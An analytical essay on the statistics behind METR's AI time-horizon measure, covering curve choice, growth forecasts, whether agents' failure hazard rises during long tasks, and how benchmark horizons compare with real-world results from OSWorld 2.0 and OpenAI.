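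The problem predates the 2026 models. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the original study had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, yet its time horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the two- to four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

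### Failing easy tasks can lengthen a time horizon

Very short tasks can also distort the curve. The 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% time horizon, which corresponds to an unusually flat slope of b = 0.6. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts if b were 1, but about once in 50 if b were 0.6. Real agents do sometimes fail trivial tasks. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so including them in the data makes the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where few tasks constrain it.

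Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent is at least as good as the real one on every task, but its 50% time horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected on 3 March had a similar effect. The fitting program subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong agent's time horizon, so the data mainly determine the left side of its curve, and a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length. For a weak agent, the data mainly determine the right side, so the 50% point falls at too short a task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models, which is why the correction lowered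 recent models' 50% time horizons the most. The correction also raised 80% time horizons for nearly all models.

### One slope for all agents, or one each

METR gives each agent its own slope. The alternative is to estimate a single slope from all the agents together, so that a few odd failures by one agent can't tilt its curve. Barry compared the two by cross-validation. He left out one family of tasks at a time from an agent's results, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing runs. The shared slope predicted them better than METR's method or any other curve he tried.

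The choice matters a good deal for Opus 4.6:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| All runs under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all agents | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, one slope for all agents | about 5 hours 45 minutes |

The two approximate figures come from reversing the noise adjustment in Barry's published results. All the figures lie in the lower part of METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's published estimate for this model is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least as far as the choice of curve is concerned.

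A shared slope makes every agent's 80% time horizon the same fraction of its 50% time horizon, here about a fifth. A chart drawn this way could not show that a new model had become more reliable on short tasks without getting better at long ones.

Barry also tried curves that allow a small chance of failure however easy the task is, and methods that follow the observed success rates without assuming a shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The estimates for other AI models varied less. Several of these curves predicted the missing runs about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which shape is correct.

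### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions, with or without a shared slope, assume that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they reanalysed METR's data. They replaced the straight line in the shared-slope method with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it could never fall, so a longer task could not count as easier. All 26 AI systems shared one spline.

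A more elaborate version used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty as the value of the spline at the task's human time, plus an adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. This version also allows for the fact that an agent's runs on one task tend to have the same outcome. If those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Another run on a task the agent has already tried therefore adds much less information than a run on a new task.

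Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They judged the predictions with four scores, including the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent passes and 0.64 if it fails, and lower is better. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both spline versions beat the straight line in all 12 comparisons.

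The spline is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, human time is a weak predictor of whether an AI will succeed, and a small improvement can greatly lengthen the time horizon. For example, if an agent passes 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, and a new version passes 4 percentage points more at every length, the time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30. On a logistic curve with b = 1, the success rate on 3-minute tasks would have to rise from 50% to 91% to produce the same tenfold increase.

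So a tenfold rise in time horizon does not always mean the same thing, and this affects how to interpret recent increases. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or seven and a half doublings. Nearly three of those doublings were in the flat stretch.

For the strongest systems, the spline and the straight line give almost the same curves, so the finding has little effect on the 2026 estimates. The estimates changed most for six systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

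They also found a coincidence that partly supports METR's chart. Their item-response version gives each system an ability score that doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved time horizons do. METR fits its straight line to an agent's results at every task length, so a flat stretch in one place barely changes the line. The chart may therefore be a very good record of ability on these tasks even where the time horizons it gives in hours are wrong.

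Nobody knows how task length relates to difficulty beyond 30 hours, where the earlier suite ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation to stay linear. If it flattened between one week and one month, time horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement, and if it steepened, they would seem to stall.

### Which growth curve fits?

The shape of the trend over time raises a separate difficulty. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the results from the revised suite, also using item-response theory. One was ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Two allowed growth to speed up, and one levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts of when models will have even odds on much longer tasks:

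| Growth curve | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are averages, and each has a range of a year or more. Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, which makes the dates later than they would be for a working month of 167 hours.

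On its website, METR justifies the exponential trend by saying that it fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A METR researcher suggested in a comment on Moss's post that some of the rival curves would fit the older models badly. Moss then added those models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

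Results since then don't show which curve is right. The roughly three doublings in the year to November 2026 are close to what Moss's exponential curve implies, but the accelerating curves differ too little from it over a single year for such a rough estimate to rule them out. METR is right that an exponential is the simplest summary of the past, but a forecast several years ahead depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

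### Are the 80% figures ten times too long?

Moss also argued that METR's 80% time horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on whether "80% success" means an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or a task picked at random from all those of that length.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) of completing a task of average difficulty. Suppose also that, among tasks that take humans the same time, half are easier, with odds 20 times better, and half are harder, with odds 20 times worse. The agent passes 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, so its chance on a random task is 58%. If its chance on the average task were 50%, it would pass 95% of the easier tasks and 5% of the harder ones, which averages to 50%, so the two definitions agree at that level.

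For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% time horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss thought METR was measuring success on tasks of average difficulty, whereas an employer would care about randomly chosen ones.

METR's researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length and never calculates an average difficulty, so the curve already includes the hard tasks. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but maintained that the method doesn't quite match either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also with random tasks, that produced 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He guessed that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real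 differences in difficulty.

Barry's results make it unlikely that METR overstates the 80% time horizon tenfold, at least for Opus 4.6 and with the current task labels. One of his methods follows the observed success rates closely instead of fitting an overall formula, so it reflects the full mix of easy and hard tasks. Before any adjustment for noise, it gives the model an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost exactly what METR's curve gives. Most of Barry's other curves suggest that METR's 80% figures are too short.

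### Why not demand 99%?

Marcus, who objects to the 50% threshold, also thinks it exaggerates how close AI models are to outgrowing METR's tasks. In May, a forecaster worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by passing nearly all the tasks. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room if one required 80% success, and more at 95%.

The 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 is around an hour. METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that, so a shortage of 40-hour tasks affects the 80% figure less than the 50% figure. But the 80% figure depends more on the choice of curve, and this dependence grows as the threshold rises. At 99%, a curve with a slope fitted to Opus 4.6 alone gives a time horizon of about 20 seconds, while a curve with a slope shared across models gives about 2 minutes.

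A rough calculation supports METR's reply that a 99% time horizon would need many more tasks, all very short and nearly flawless. On 100 tasks of one length, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time should fail one and an agent that succeeds 98% of the time should fail two, but chance could easily produce that difference. With 400 tasks, the expected failures are four and eight, which is only just enough to tell the agents apart. METR's whole revised suite has 228 tasks, spread over lengths from a second to 30 hours.

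METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, since those two are so similar. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from the same fitted curve and will grow at the same rate unless its slope changes. So Marcus is still right to complain that nobody has shown how fast models are improving at 95% or 99% success.

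## Do agents become less reliable the longer they work?

METR has too few short tasks to measure a 99% time horizon, but researchers could estimate one if they knew how an agent's hazard changes during a task. The hazard is the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of the task, given that it has not failed yet. Researchers disagree about whether it stays constant, rises as the agent's mistakes accumulate, or falls once the agent has got past a difficult start.

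Comparing long runs with short ones doesn't show whether agents become less reliable the longer they work, because errors often make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. This problem affects comparisons of both benchmark runs and runs from deployed use.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest answer, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays:

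p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. An agent with h = 120 minutes has a 0.58% chance of failing in each minute. It passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. Its 80% time horizon is 0.322 × 120, or about 39 minutes, compared with 30 minutes on METR's logistic curve with b = 1.

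Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent must pass all of them. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it completes both only 25% of the time. This reasoning also implies that agents rarely recover from mistakes, since otherwise a failed subtask would not ruin the whole task.

He fitted the curve to charts of METR's results for six agents and judged that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% time horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The formula can fit later models much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, over three times METR's estimate of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

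The people METR timed did not follow the formula either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the chart combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

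### Ord's revision

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The fitted values were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. At 0.6, each doubling of the elapsed time lowers the hazard by about a quarter. For people, k was about 0.37. Better models had lower hazards throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

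The table compares three curves for an agent with a time horizon of two hours.

| Human time of task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

For a given 50% time horizon, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than an agent with a constant hazard. The agent's 99% time horizon would be 104 seconds with a constant hazard but 6 seconds with a falling one (k = 0.6). If time horizons double every four months, the 99% time horizon would lag the 50% time horizon by about two years with the constant hazard and nearly three and a half years with the falling one. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull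 curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible, but he concludes that 99% time horizons are very uncertain.

### How uneven tasks imitate a falling hazard

The fitted values of k come from comparing different tasks, some of which are harder than others of the same length, so they do not show that the hazard falls during a task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant within each group, with a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. The last column of the table gives the apparent chance of failing per half-hour, calculated from the fall in the average since the row above.

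| Human time of task | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Average | Apparent failure rate per half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 50% | under 0.01% | 25% | 4% |

The apparent failure rate drops from 27% to 4%, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works on a given task. From two hours onward, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the average mostly reflects the agent's performance on those tasks. Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote to his original essay.

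Zhao proved that any logistic curve like METR's with a slope b of 1 or less could come from tasks that all have constant hazards, if the hazards differ enough from task to task. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise. The curve for Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 0.6, is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. Testing agents on more tasks would give a more precise curve, but would not help to choose between these explanations.

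### Running the same task again

Repeated runs show how much tasks vary in difficulty for an agent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19% of the runs. It passed all five runs on 12 of the tasks, whereas an agent with a 19% chance on every task would do so on about one task in 3,700. It passed another 12 tasks on some runs but not others, and a single run could not have distinguished these from the tasks it passed every time.

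Agents also differ in how much their results vary on the same task. Out of 50 of the tasks, the share on which an agent's results varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at a task, so even an agent that can't do a task is perfectly consistent if it fails every time.

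Zhao used repeated runs to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a two-hour task twice as to pass a four-hour task of the same kind once, because both involve four hours of work at the same risk per minute. This is true of easy tasks and of hard ones, so it is also true of any mixture. In the two-group example, the agent passes both runs on 71% of the easy two-hour tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones. The average is 36%, the same as its success rate on four-hour tasks.

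If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a two-hour task twice as to pass a four-hour task once. If the hazard rises as the agent works, the second half of the four-hour task is riskier than the first, so the single task that matches two passes on a two-hour task is shorter than four hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than four hours. Zhao measures the gap between the two lengths in doublings, so a value of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower value a rising one and a higher value a falling one. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.93), so two passes on a two-hour task would be about as likely as one pass on a task of just under three hours.

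None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard, because no model's interval was entirely above 1. Signs of a rising hazard were common among the frontier models (those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes). The table counts the frontier models whose interval was entirely below 1.

| Data included | Original suite | Revised suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
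| All tasks, weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

On the revised suite, the result disappears when the analysis uses only the tasks that METR timed with people. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which probably explains part of this. But the median estimate across all eligible models also changed, from 0.66 on all tasks to 0.78 on timed tasks. It was 0.98 on tasks with estimated times, though that figure covers fewer models. Zhao suggests that the groups may contain different kinds of task or that the human times may contain errors, but could not determine which explains the difference. The original suite shares 155 tasks with the revised one, so it is not an independent check.

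### What Zhao has to assume

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If a server fault makes every run fail on one afternoon, the affected tasks will look consistently hard, which biases the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao guarded against this by comparing runs from batches at least an hour apart, but a fault that recurred in later batches would still distort the result.

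The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not change it. Success must follow a logistic curve as tasks get longer, which is doubtful given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao tried a more flexible curve, every interval included 1. Random errors in timing people are less worrying because they would tend to hide a rising hazard.

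Even if all of this holds, the result describes what happens during a task only if the first two hours of a four-hour task resemble a two-hour task. This cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. It is a strong assumption, because the suite excludes work that is trivial to split. A four-hour task may require a harder idea than a two-hour one, and an agent that lacks the idea will fail however little work it has done.

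An agent that always passed some tasks and always failed the rest would get a value of 0, the strongest possible sign of a rising hazard. The high agreement between METR's repeated runs may therefore mean that agents get worse as they work, or only that human time is an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for agents.

### Experiments that control the length

Researchers can avoid comparing unlike tasks by making one kind of task longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built this way, with families of agent tasks that need more and more steps.

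Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reduced the task to carrying out a plan. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no outside knowledge or planning.

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times longer. But this calculation assumes constant accuracy, and in tests by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, almost always got the first step right, yet its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues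 scored each addition separately from the total it started with, so the decline in accuracy was not just old errors carried forward.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models stayed almost perfect with one, but the more errors they saw in their earlier answers, the more likely they were to make new ones.

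Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. The decline may therefore matter less for current agents, which usually reason. But Sinha and colleagues found similar patterns in 20% to 48% of the failed runs they read from three agent benchmarks, though they acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective.

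### When a mistake lasts

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a rising hazard can come from the task itself. Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning switched off, processed 400 records in a row, counting them, adding two numbers from each and flagging any code it had seen before. The hazard of an error in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, but the model never miscounted.

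But the second half was harder, because a code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in the sequence. The model showed no sign of decline on codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It did begin to flag new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

Serval then tested recovery by adding 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When it received a reminder of the correct count before each later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. A small error can therefore persist until something in the task reveals it. Failed tests and error messages often reveal errors to software agents, so they may recover more often than this model did without reminders.

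*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older or smaller models on synthetic tasks meant to represent production workflows. In the most realistic task, an agent follows a hidden chain, using a tool at each step to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded on two-step chains, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on 16-step chains. The table shows results for the three strongest models, along with the 16-step success rate predicted from their eight-step results, assuming a constant hazard.

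| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

All three did worse at 16 steps than they would have if the chance of failure at each step were constant. The individual figures are rough, and one small model did better at 16 steps than at four, but the drops for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are large.

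Mittal's other evidence of a rising hazard is weaker. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This average seems to include steps taken after an agent had gone wrong, whereas the hazard is the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed. If agents rarely recover, as Mittal reports, average accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant.

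The study's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. Mittal projects a 42% success rate at eight steps and 24% at 100, based on an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but the stated formula gives 2% (0.61⁸) at eight steps and practically zero at 100.

The two studies found opposite effects from shortening an agent's record. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its recent turns improved accuracy, while in Mittal's tests success fell faster with added steps when the record was shortened. The difference probably comes from the tasks. To keep a running total, a model needs only the latest value, so old turns contain little except mistakes to copy. An agent on a less repetitive task may need the earlier work that shortening removes.

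### Testing this on long software tasks

Repeated runs leave little doubt that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and this variation alone could produce the falling hazard that Ord described. The controlled experiments show that mistakes can persist and cause further mistakes, though mainly in simple tasks and in models that do not reason first. Neither kind of study measures how often a current agent recovers from its mistakes during hours of real programming.

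Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested portions of the same task and inserting errors into some of the runs. For example, evaluators could divide an eight-hour project at one, two and four hours and check the work at each point. If failures became more frequent in the second half, they could start new runs at the four-hour point from a correct state. If the new runs failed just as often, the second half would be a harder part of the project. If they did much better, the agent's own earlier work probably caused many of the original failures. Evaluators could also plant a bug in the first hour to measure how often the agent notices and repairs a mistake before building on it.

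## Do time horizons predict performance on real work?

Real programming jobs differ from METR's tasks in more than length, so an agent with a time horizon of a working week may be unable to do most of what a programmer does in a week.

### What the test tasks leave out

At a company that needs a conversion script like the one in munge_data, two departments may disagree about what a column means, a colleague may change the files halfway through, and a faulty run may overwrite records that nobody has backed up. In the test, the rules and files are fixed, and the agent can run a bad script any number of times.

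Kwa and colleagues acknowledge several ways their tasks differ from real work, in a list that Witkin quotes. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None of them involves working with or against other agents, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Few penalise a single mistake or require the agent to use a scarce resource well. Lee adds that people at work sometimes have to find out what needs doing, that their goals may change during a project, and that they may still disagree at the end about whether the result is good.

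Kwa and colleagues rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 features of this kind, which they call messiness factors. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Witkin says no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more like real work.

That 30% does not isolate the effect of messiness, since messy tasks may also be longer, and it describes models from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. But even their messier tasks are tidy compared with most jobs. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so their data can't show how agents perform on work that messy.

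Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He matched 35 of the task families in the original study to METR's ratings of this risk, and found that 11 have public solutions and another 10 consist of public tasks. Memorised answers would raise test scores without helping on real work, such as fixing a new bug that has no published solution. Most time horizons changed only slightly when Barry left out the suite's public tasks, which suggests that the effect is small. However, Barry removed a smaller share of the tasks than Witkin considers risky.

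In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that agents rarely perform as well in real-world scenarios as in benchmarks. Part of the reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Models therefore improve fastest on work that a program can check easily, and benchmarks consist mostly of such work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

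The choice of tasks may also make growth look faster than it is. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. A task that nobody expects models to manage for ten years is unlikely to enter the suite, so the suite may have too few tasks that test slowly improving abilities.

### Other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the success curve to nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both the time horizon and the curve's slope. For those with only an overall score, it assumed the average slope from its own tasks and found the time horizon that would produce that score.

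This shortcut works badly when an agent's time horizon is far from the typical task length. If every task took 10 minutes and an agent passed 90% of them, its time horizon would be 90 minutes with b = 1 but about six and a half hours with b = 0.6.

Leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A fiftyfold gap is five to six doublings, which puts computer use a little under two years behind at one doubling every four months. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

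For some kinds of work, a task's length hardly affects whether a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can skip to the relevant part of a long video, so answering a question about an hour-long video can take less than an hour. METR does not calculate a time horizon when the relation between length and success is this weak. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. With b = 1, the odds would double.

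The nine benchmarks also cover little of the economy. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks test almost none of their main skills. AI agents may be even further behind on physical work. In its list of limitations, METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

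### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, includes some of what METR's tasks leave out. Its 108 tasks take place in ordinary desktop programs and imitation websites, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim, for example, the agent must follow a written tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts and react to an email that arrives while it is working. It must also notice an inconsistency and ask a simulated user about it.

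Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. It scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes each.

Longer tasks could explain much of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%, so the drop isn't proof that the older benchmark was misleading. If every task had its benchmark's median length, a success curve with a time horizon of about 16 minutes and a slope of b = 0.75 would give both scores. This match is weak evidence, because two scores can always be matched by adjusting two numbers, but the slope is within the range found in METR's data. A time horizon of 16 minutes would be about 45 times shorter than METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The gap between computer use and software work therefore seems to be about as large as METR found in 2025.

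The time a task takes a person still predicts only part of what agents find difficult. Tasks that are easy for people often remained hard for the agents, and the researchers conclude that the progress measured by time horizons carries over only partially to computer use. In the first OSWorld, about 75% of the failures that its researchers examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents could operate the programs but forgot instructions, missed new messages and guessed instead of asking. An agent that forgets one constraint in the first ten minutes can lose all the credit for completing the task. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

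### Success rates inside OpenAI

Some evidence now comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often coding agents complete real tasks that its research staff give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, gives the latest figures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures, not published by OpenAI. The calculation draws METR's success curve through the two success rates for each month, and treats every task in a band as having the band's middle length (about 2 hours 50 minutes for one band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the other).

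| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Both labels are much less certain than METR's. OpenAI described how it makes them in an earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. An AI agent classifies each session as a success or a failure. The human times are estimates, but the post does not say who or what produces the estimates, or whether they are for an OpenAI researcher or a newcomer. OpenAI has since updated the method.

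OpenAI's September analysis also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate substantially. If 40 out of 100 sessions succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear, the reported success rate is 40 out of 87, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%, depending on how many of the unclear sessions succeeded.

These tasks are the ones researchers decided to delegate, and were not chosen to be representative. Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October, ranging from 69% for communication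 to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

A change in what people delegate can therefore look like progress. If a third of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for finished models, agents would succeed 43% of the time at the rates above. If the shares were reversed, they would succeed 61% of the time without having improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the increase. But according to the September post, researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work, and if the tasks within each time band are getting harder, agents have improved more than the success rates suggest.

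How much help the agents received matters too. The November headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

### Naam's criticism

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that time horizon charts are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's results to current models gives 80% time horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

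Part of the gap comes from extrapolation. Naam predicted the newest models' time horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, rather than using measured ones. The longest 80% time horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap at OpenAI would be a factor of 15. This factor is based on a measured time horizon, but it is probably too low because OpenAI's October models are newer than Claude Mythos Preview.

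Differences in labelling could explain most of the remaining gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own staff would take, OpenAI might label a task as 30 minutes to under two hours when METR would label it as nine hours. Naam puts this difference at up to ten times, which he considers too small to explain the gap.

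No single cause has to explain the whole gap, because the causes multiply. When maintainers rather than automatic tests judged agents' code, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 50 minutes to 8, a factor of about six. If OpenAI's classifier were that much stricter than METR's scoring programs, and its time labels were six times shorter, the two together would produce a 36-fold gap. Nobody has shown that either factor is six at OpenAI, so this calculation shows only that the gap could arise even if agents were as capable at work as in tests.

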